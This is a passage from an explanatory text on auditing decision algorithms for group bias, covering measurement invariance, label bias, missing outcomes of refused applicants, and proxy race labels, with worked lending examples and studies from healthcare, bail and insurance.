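The auditor fits the one-factor model to all the indicators in both groups, then requires equal loadings, then equal intercepts, and then equal error variances. The auditor rejects any restriction that makes the model fit significantly worse. *Development and preliminary validation of the Brief Self-Compassion Inventory* follows this sequence to check whether a questionnaire works the same way across genders, cancer types and cancer stages.

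Test-makers also check individual questions for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest an equivalent check for machine learning, such as comparing the incomes of people in different groups who have the same predicted chance of repayment.

That comparison needs a measure of ability, and test-makers usually use the total test score, which includes the question they are checking. If every question understates one group's ability equally, the total does too, and the comparison doesn't detect the bias. Noise in the total can also make a fair question look biased, just as a noisy credit score made a fair lender look biased.

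Using a factor model instead of the total reduces the noise problem, but the auditor must still assume that at least one indicator, called an anchor, works the same way in both groups. Suppose the lender's three indicators all use the same scale and have loadings of 1.

| Indicator | Group 2's average minus group 1's | Shift, with rent as the anchor | Shift, with the credit score as the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
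| Credit score | −1.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Rent payments | −1.0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Bank balance | −1.0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Implied difference in Q | | −1.0 | −1.3 |

The records are equally consistent with the credit score understating group 2's creditworthiness and with the rent and bank records overstating it. To choose an anchor, the auditor must already know which indicator is unbiased, but the test was meant to determine that.

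A common solution is to trust the majority of the indicators, here the rent and bank records. This fails if most of the indicators share a fault. If all three understated group 2 by 0.3, each would show a difference of −1.3, and the auditor would conclude that measurement was invariant and that the groups were further apart than they are. Evidence from outside the model, such as a finding that the bureau ignores rent, is more useful.

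In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) tested the SAT college entrance exam with data from 176 American colleges and universities, using critical reading as the anchor. Among students with the same level of the common factor, Black students' maths scores averaged 0.35 standard deviations below White students', and Hispanic students' averaged 0.19 below. The Black–White difference was significant at the 1% level in 184 of 247 student cohorts for maths and in none for writing.

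This is strong evidence that the maths test behaved differently from the other two, but weaker evidence that it was biased. Two of the three tests are about language, so the common factor may mostly reflect verbal skill. The shift in maths scores could then be a real difference in mathematical skill, which a college may legitimately care about. Meredith argues that bias probably comes from additional hidden traits that are irrelevant to the test's purpose, and somebody has to judge whether a trait is irrelevant.

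In the same data, Black students' first-year college grades averaged 0.19 points lower than those of White students with the same test scores and school grades. Correcting for noise in the test scores reduced the difference only to 0.17. The difference was no longer statistically significant in 41 of the 153 cohorts where it had been before the correction, but since the average barely moved, some of those changes may be due to less precise estimates. Borsboom and colleagues had suggested that noise might partly explain such findings, and here it seems to explain only a small part.

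An auditor who finds one biased indicator can still use the others. The usual remedy, called partial invariance, lets the biased indicator's intercept differ between groups and holds the other intercepts equal. In simulations of survey scales, *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) found that this recovered the true group differences better than ignoring the bias or forcing every intercept to be equal. The remedy still depends on correctly identifying which indicators are biased.

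In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) applied several indicators to a medical risk score. When the score predicted healthcare costs, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, even after the researchers adjusted for race. Most of that difference disappeared when they predicted a hidden "health" factor that reflected chronic conditions and other measures as well as costs. Their indicators were outcomes rather than inputs, but the method has the same weakness, because a fault shared by all the indicators would pass into the hidden factor.

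*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts invariance testing to a model's prediction errors. The method searches for groups whose errors have a different average, which indicates a shift, or a different spread, which indicates noise. For example, an essay-scoring model might mark non-native speakers consistently too low, or erratically. The method can find such groups without a predefined list, but it compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it would find almost nothing in the lender's shifted score, where group 2's errors differ from group 1's by an average of only 0.04 in Q.

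### How noise and shift affect each test

The table applies the audits described so far to the running example. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the lender uses only the score, the groups are the same size, and repayment depends only on Q and luck. Gaps are measured on the scale that Q and the score share.

| Test | Noisy score | Noisy score that is also 0.3 too low for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule, cutoff of 0 | ratio of 0.37, entirely from the difference in Q | ratio of 0.24, with no sign of how much the shift contributed |
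| Conditional parity given the score, limits set from Q | false gap of 0.2 against group 2 | false gap of 0.04 in its favour |
| Conditional parity given the score, limits set from the score | no gap | no gap, so the auditor misses the shift |
| Risk-adjusted regression | lender seems to favour group 2 by 0.25 | gap of only 0.05 against group 2 |
| Coefficient-shift test | score seems to be partly a proxy, because its weight falls 4% when A joins | weight rises 1%, so the score seems harmless |
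| Input accountability, with Q known | pass | fail, correctly |
| Changing the group marker | pass | pass, because the score stays the same |
| Outcome test at the cutoff | lender seems lenient towards group 2 | almost no difference |
| Robust outcome test | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Causal test that accepts effects through ability and treats the score as ability | false direct effect of 0.2 if the lender sets limits from Q | shift counts as an acceptable effect of ability |

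The input accountability test detects the shifted score because it compares people with the same Q, as measurement invariance requires. If it matched people on repayment instead of Q, even an invariant score would fail the test.

Collecting data on more applicants won't show whether the score is shifted for one group. Suppose the auditor finds that group 2 scores 1 point lower on average and gets limits $5,000 lower. If the score is noisy but not shifted, a lender that sets limits from Q and ignores group would produce exactly these averages. If the score understates group 2's Q by 0.3, the true difference in Q is only 0.7, which justifies a $3,500 difference in limits, and the lender is setting group 2's limits $1,500 lower than Q justifies. The auditor should therefore run a sensitivity analysis over several assumed shifts, so that someone who knows how the bureau builds its scores can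 judge which shifts are plausible.

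## When the recorded outcome or the group label is wrong

A lender's record of who repaid can be less accurate for one group than for the other, and it leaves out the applicants the lender refused. The auditor may also have to guess which group each applicant belongs to. These faults affect different tests, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix any of them.

### Healthcare costs as a measure of need

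American health systems use software to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used program that predicted each patient's future healthcare costs. Health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick White patients.

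Among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with similar scores, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The choice of outcome caused this, not poor prediction. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the program predicted cost equally well for Black and White patients. An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have passed the program. Computer scientists call a recorded outcome a label, and they call it label bias when the record misstates the true outcome differently for different groups.

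### A lender that passes on its own records

Suppose each group has 500 stronger applicants, who repay 95% of the time, and 500 weaker ones, who repay 85% of the time. The lender's staff record loans paid late as repaid in group 1 but as defaults in group 2, which lowers group 2's recorded repayment rate by 10 percentage points. The records come from a period when the lender approved everyone.

The lender now trains a model on these records and approves anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%. The model doesn't receive A, but its inputs together reveal each applicant's group.

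| | True repayment | Recorded repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, stronger | 95% | 95% | approved |
| Group 1, weaker | 85% | 85% | approved |
| Group 2, stronger | 95% | 85% | approved |
| Group 2, weaker | 85% | 75% | refused |

Risk-adjusted regression finds no gap, because the lender makes the same decision for applicants with the same recorded risk, whichever group they are in. If the regression adjusted for true repayment rates instead, it would find a gap of 50 points. The outcome test at the cutoff also finds no gap, because the least creditworthy borrowers in each group have a recorded repayment rate of 85%, although their true rates are 85% in group 1 and 95% in group 2.

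Other tests that use repayment also miss the double standard. The ordinary outcome test suggests that the lender favours group 2, because its borrowers have a recorded repayment rate of 85%, compared with 90% for group 1. The robust outcome test is inconclusive, although it would detect the double standard if the records were right. The coefficient-shift test passes the model's score because the score predicts recorded repayment equally well in both groups.

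A fair lender would do worse on these tests. If it approved everyone, its weakest borrowers in group 2 would have a recorded repayment rate of 75%, so it would seem too lenient towards them. The four-fifths rule doesn't use repayment, so it still flags the biased lender, which approves group 2 half as often as group 1. But that lender can cite its faulty records to defend the difference.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

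Criminal justice has the same problem, because courts want to predict offending but usually have data only on arrests and convictions. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites research from Seattle, where police were concentrated in certain areas and, as a result, arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than White people who did the same.

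Suppose half the people in each of two areas offend often and half offend occasionally. In any year, police in the heavily policed area arrest 80% of frequent offenders and 40% of occasional ones. In the other area, they arrest 40% and 10%. Among people arrested last year, the figures are:

| | Frequent offenders | Arrested again this year |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed area | 67% | 67% |
| Lightly policed area | 80% | 34% |

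Adding the area to a model improves its predictions of arrest but makes it rank people from the heavily policed area as higher risk. Those people are less likely to be frequent offenders, because an arrest record there is weaker evidence of frequent offending.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a general rule. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, X the features already in the model, and Z the feature that someone wants to add. If the prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out makes the model at least as accurate about Y when

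Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If Y′ differs from Y only by noise unrelated to the features, adding Z can't hurt. The auditor can compute the second covariance from the records, but computing the first requires knowing the true outcome.

In data on 25,918 felony arrests, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate true offending. When the researchers assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, a model using only age and past arrests ranked people better than one that also used the area. The model with the area did better when they assumed a sufficiently strong link in the opposite direction. The arrest data couldn't show which assumption was right.

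A synthetic version of the healthcare program's data records how many chronic diseases patients went on to have, which is a better measure of the true outcome than cost. Two models learned to predict costs. One used 150 predictors, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only 128 measures of current health. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the program had, and it also selected more Black patients.

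This complicates the earlier advice to include A when estimating risk for an audit. In the lender example, a risk model that used only applicants' strength would predict a 90% chance of repayment for stronger applicants and 80% for weaker ones, whatever their group. The audit would then find that the lender approves all weaker applicants in group 1 and none in group 2. But if group 2 really did repay less often, leaving A out would create a false gap. An auditor who suspects label bias should run the audit with and without A and, if the results differ, investigate how staff record defaults.

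### Using better or several outcomes

The best remedy is a more accurate record of the outcome, even if the auditor can get it for only some people. In the lender's case, an auditor could check a random sample of recorded defaults against bank statements. If late payers in group 2 turn out to have paid in full, the auditor can estimate how far the records understate that group's repayment and correct the tests.

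When no single outcome is reliable, an auditor can combine several. Boeschoten and colleagues estimated a hidden "health" factor from eight indicators, including costs, chronic conditions, blood pressure and laboratory results. They included race when fitting the model, then assigned everyone the same race when predicting.

Their model estimates that White patients' care cost 21.9% more than that of equally healthy Black patients. The paper's text states this direction, which agrees with Obermeyer's findings, but the caption of the results table implies the reverse. The number of active chronic conditions, which researchers had used to expose the bias in costs, also differed strongly by race among patients with the same estimated health. Patients must see a doctor to be diagnosed, so this count may also understate the needs of people with poor access to care.

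Another approach is to limit what the model can learn from biased labels. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions staff's scores, from 4 to 20, as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points. They trained models on numerical summaries of the application texts.

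To measure bias, they changed names, pronouns and other signs of sex in each application and compared the predicted scores. Their theory gives

advantage of male version = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

The first number is the model's bias when the labels are correct, and 0.912 measures how strongly the changes alter the model's estimate of the applicant's sex. When b is 2.5, the male version scores about 3.9 points higher. Under an admissions policy that took the top 20%, the share of women then fell almost to zero. Removing the signs of sex from the text didn't solve the problem, because a model could still predict an applicant's sex with an AUC of 0.81.

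Islev and colleagues then replaced the text summaries with 396 features that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. This method nearly eliminated the difference between male and female versions, and selected more women and better applicants than the other methods tested. The experiment favoured it because the features closely matched what staff used to produce the "correct" scores.

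The method can also leave label bias in the weights, as Islev and colleagues acknowledge. If women do more public service and biased labels understate women's merit, the model will learn to give public service too little weight. Changing the applicant's name wouldn't reveal this, so an auditor still needs evidence about the labels.

### Outcomes of people who were refused

Even perfect repayment records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Outcome tests don't need this information because they compare only borrowers, but risk-adjusted regression and comparisons of error rates require an estimate of how every applicant would have done. The results of a coefficient-shift test run only on borrowers may not hold for all applicants.

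Suppose 100 people in group 2 have identical files. A loan officer interviews them and approves the 50 who seem most reliable, of whom 90% repay. Of the other 50, 60% would have repaid. A risk model trained on the borrowers gives all 100 a 90% chance of repaying, so the officer seems to have refused 50 people who were as likely to repay as those approved. An audit that relies on this model exaggerates how harshly the officer treats group 2. If the officer had screened group 1 this way instead, the same error could hide bias against group 2.

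Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, use differences between decision-makers to estimate the missing outcomes. If a bank assigns applications at random, each loan officer sees a similar mix of people, and an officer who approved everyone would reveal the default rate among all applicants. No such officer may exist, but the auditor can extend the trend among the others:

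| Share of group 2 approved | Default rate among those approved |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 100% (estimated) | 14% |

The auditor repeats this for group 1, and also estimates how often the audited model would approve people in each group who would default. With these figures and the model's overall approval rates, the auditor can compare the groups' approval rates among people who would repay and among people who wouldn't, without knowing any individual refused applicant's outcome.

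Arnold and colleagues applied the method to 595,186 New York City bail cases, which courts had assigned more or less at random to 268 judges. They built an algorithm that predicted, without using race, whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. When set to release 73% of defendants, the city's average rate, it recommended release 10.4 percentage points more often for White defendants than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points.

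The estimates imply that the algorithm would release about 65% of the White defendants who would commit misconduct and 49% of the Black defendants who would. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the racial gap in release rates was small enough to be due to chance. An auditor who compared only this second group could therefore have missed most of the difference.

Using only released defendants lowered the estimated gap by just 1.2 points. That is reassuring for New York, where judges released most people, but a lender that refuses most applicants has to extend the trend much further. The method also doesn't correct label bias. A new arrest counts as misconduct, so heavier policing of released Black defendants would distort the results even if every outcome were known. The objection about what "equally qualified" means also applies, because the method compares people by how they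 would actually turn out.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, trace such a gap to individual inputs. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, they show that

gap in risk score = sum of (gap in each input × its weight)

where both gaps compare people with the same outcome. If Black defendants have 0.5 more past convictions than White defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and each conviction adds 4 points to the risk score, convictions contribute 2 points to the gap. In the New York data, a conventional model's risk scores were 2.5 points higher for Black defendants at equal misconduct potential. Subtracting each input's gap before training removed this difference. Together with the correction for missing outcomes, it also reduced the average squared error by 12.1%. But the adjustment uses each person's race, so it may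 count as disparate treatment.

A lender that uses one model for everyone has no lenient and strict loan officers to compare, so it would have to rely on a few randomly approved applications and accept some losses on them.

### People who never enter the records

The lender has files on the people it refused, but police records usually leave out everyone officers saw and didn't stop. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that if officers discriminate when deciding whom to stop, comparisons among the people they stopped are biased as well.

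Suppose officers stop 100 White people, all for serious reasons, and 200 Black people, half for serious reasons and half for trivial ones. In serious stops, they use force against 20% of White people and 30% of Black people. In trivial stops, they use force 5% of the time. In the records, officers used force against 20% of White people and 17.5% of Black people overall. The trivial stops hide the harsher treatment of Black people in serious stops and reverse the gap.

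*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) argues that researchers can still measure discrimination in a later decision, such as the use of force, if they count only discrimination that occurs after the stop. This requires "subset ignorability", which roughly means that stopped people with the same recorded details would face the same chance of force if officers treated them as the same race. In the example, the condition fails if the records omit the reason for the stop, but if that reason is recorded, comparing serious stops reveals the 10-point gap.

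Knox and colleagues reply in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that subset ignorability can hold only if the bias from selecting stopped people exactly cancels the bias from omitted variables, which they don't consider a basis for a credible estimate. Their own method gives a range instead, but a *Corrigendum* shows that it needs a figure for the severity of racial bias in the stops. Researchers have to get that figure from outside the records of force.

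The dispute is most serious when officers act on things they don't write down. It matters less for a lender's model whose inputs the auditor knows, but the files still leave out people whom staff discouraged from applying. In *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) use differences in how readily officers make arrests to estimate the racial make-up of the wider population at risk of arrest. An auditor could do something similar with branches that differ in how readily they accept applications, as long as similar people visit each branch.

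### Guessing groups from surnames and addresses

A common formula for guessing applicants' groups is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines census figures on surnames and places. For someone with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group 2 and the other 70% belong to group 1. The applicant's postcode is home to 0.4% of everyone in group 2 and 0.1% of everyone in group 1. Multiplying each group's surname share by its postcode percentage gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for group 2 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for group 1. The probability that the applicant belongs to group 2 is therefore 0.12 / 0.19, or 63%, so adding the postcode changes the more likely group from group 1 to group 2.

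The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same group. This is often false, because relatives with the same surname may live near each other. American regulators used such guesses in car-loan cases, starting with an $80 million action against Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether the guesses were reliable enough to support such penalties.

### Why guessed labels can shrink or inflate a gap

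Suppose 80% of the people whom an auditor labels as minority really are, and 95% of those labelled majority really are. A lender charges minority borrowers $100 more. The labelled minority group pays 0.80 × $100 = $80 more than a majority borrower would, and the labelled majority group pays 0.05 × $100 = $5 more. The measured gap is therefore $75. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (0.80 + 0.95 − 1)

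as long as mislabelled people pay the same as others in their true group. With these error rates, a true gap of 6 percentage points would appear as 4.5 and fall below the five-point threshold in Colorado's draft test for life insurers.

However, when an auditor guesses people's group from where they live, the people mislabelled are often unusual for their group. Suppose 60 of 100 people in group 2 live in South, compared with 10 of 100 in group 1, and a lender charges everyone in South $100 more. The true average gap between the groups is $60 − $10 = $50. If the auditor labels everyone in South as group 2 and everyone in North as group 1, the measured gap is $100, which is the difference between the neighbourhoods.

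In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) found both effects in North Carolina. They matched 1.85 million voters who had stated their race with the average car insurance premiums for their zip code, age and sex. They then guessed each voter's race from first name, surname and address. Of the voters this method labelled Black, 74% had stated that they were Black, but it labelled about a third of all Black voters as White.

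| Monthly premium compared with White voters | Black voters | Hispanic voters |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | $2.66 more | $3.55 more |
| Expected from mixing alone | $1.71 more | $2.52 more |
| Guessed race | $3.42 more | $3.32 more |

Mixing alone would have shrunk the gap for Black voters by about a third, but the actual guesses of race inflated it by more than a quarter. The guesses were less accurate in zip codes with an unusual racial make-up, and the errors still correlated with premiums after the researchers controlled for that make-up and for local income, poverty and unemployment. The inflation also remained when the main comparison controlled for age, sex and these local conditions. The gap for Black voters was $1.74 with stated race and $2.27 with guessed race.

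An auditor therefore can't assume that guessed labels always understate discrimination. Errors in these labels affect every test that compares groups, including the four-fifths rule, conditional parity and outcome tests, but not input-swap tests, where the auditor sets the group marker.

### Bounds and corrections for guessed labels

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022), as Xin and colleagues explain, show that guesses about group membership alone usually can't determine the true gap, and they calculate the range of gaps that fit the data. Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and postcode, half of them belong to each group, and the lender approves 50. Those 50 could all be from group 1 or all from group 2. But if 95 of the applicants belong to group 2, at least 45 of the approved applicants must too, so group 2's approval rate is between 47% and 53%. The range is narrow only when names and addresses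 predict group membership well.

A small sample with known groups can narrow it. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) computes two estimates from the probabilities, without assigning anyone to a single group. The first counts each person partly in both groups, so someone with an 86% chance of being in group 2 counts as 0.86 of a member of that group. The second is the slope from regressing the price on the probability.

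In the North and South example, 86% of people in South and 31% of those in North belong to group 2. The table compares the lender that charges $100 more in South with one that charges $100 more to everyone in group 2, wherever they live.

| Gap between groups | Lender that charges by address | Lender that charges by group |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | $50 | $100 |
| Each person assigned to the likelier group | $100 | $55 |
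| Weighted by probability | $50 | $27 |
| Slope on probability | $182 | $100 |

The last two estimates bracket the true gap here. Elzayn and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the link between price and actual group among people with the same probability, and the link between price and probability among people in the same actual group, are both positive or both negative. The auditor checks both links in the sample with known groups. In the experiments by Elzayn and colleagues, the ranges were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

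McCartan and colleagues' BIRDiE method produces a single corrected estimate by using surnames to separate group differences from neighbourhood differences. People in the same area with different surnames face the same local prices, so differences in their outcomes are better evidence about group. Xin and colleagues explain that the method assumes surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded features. This is plausible for a scoring model that never sees names, but much less so for a language model that reads them, or where surnames also distinguish richer and poorer communities within one racial group.

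Asking people directly avoids these assumptions, though those who answer may differ from those who don't. Elzayn and colleagues describe how Meta has worked with the polling company YouGov to ask users their race outside Meta's platform, with technical privacy protections. A lender could use a similar survey to check its guesses about race without giving its loan staff or model access to anyone's answer.
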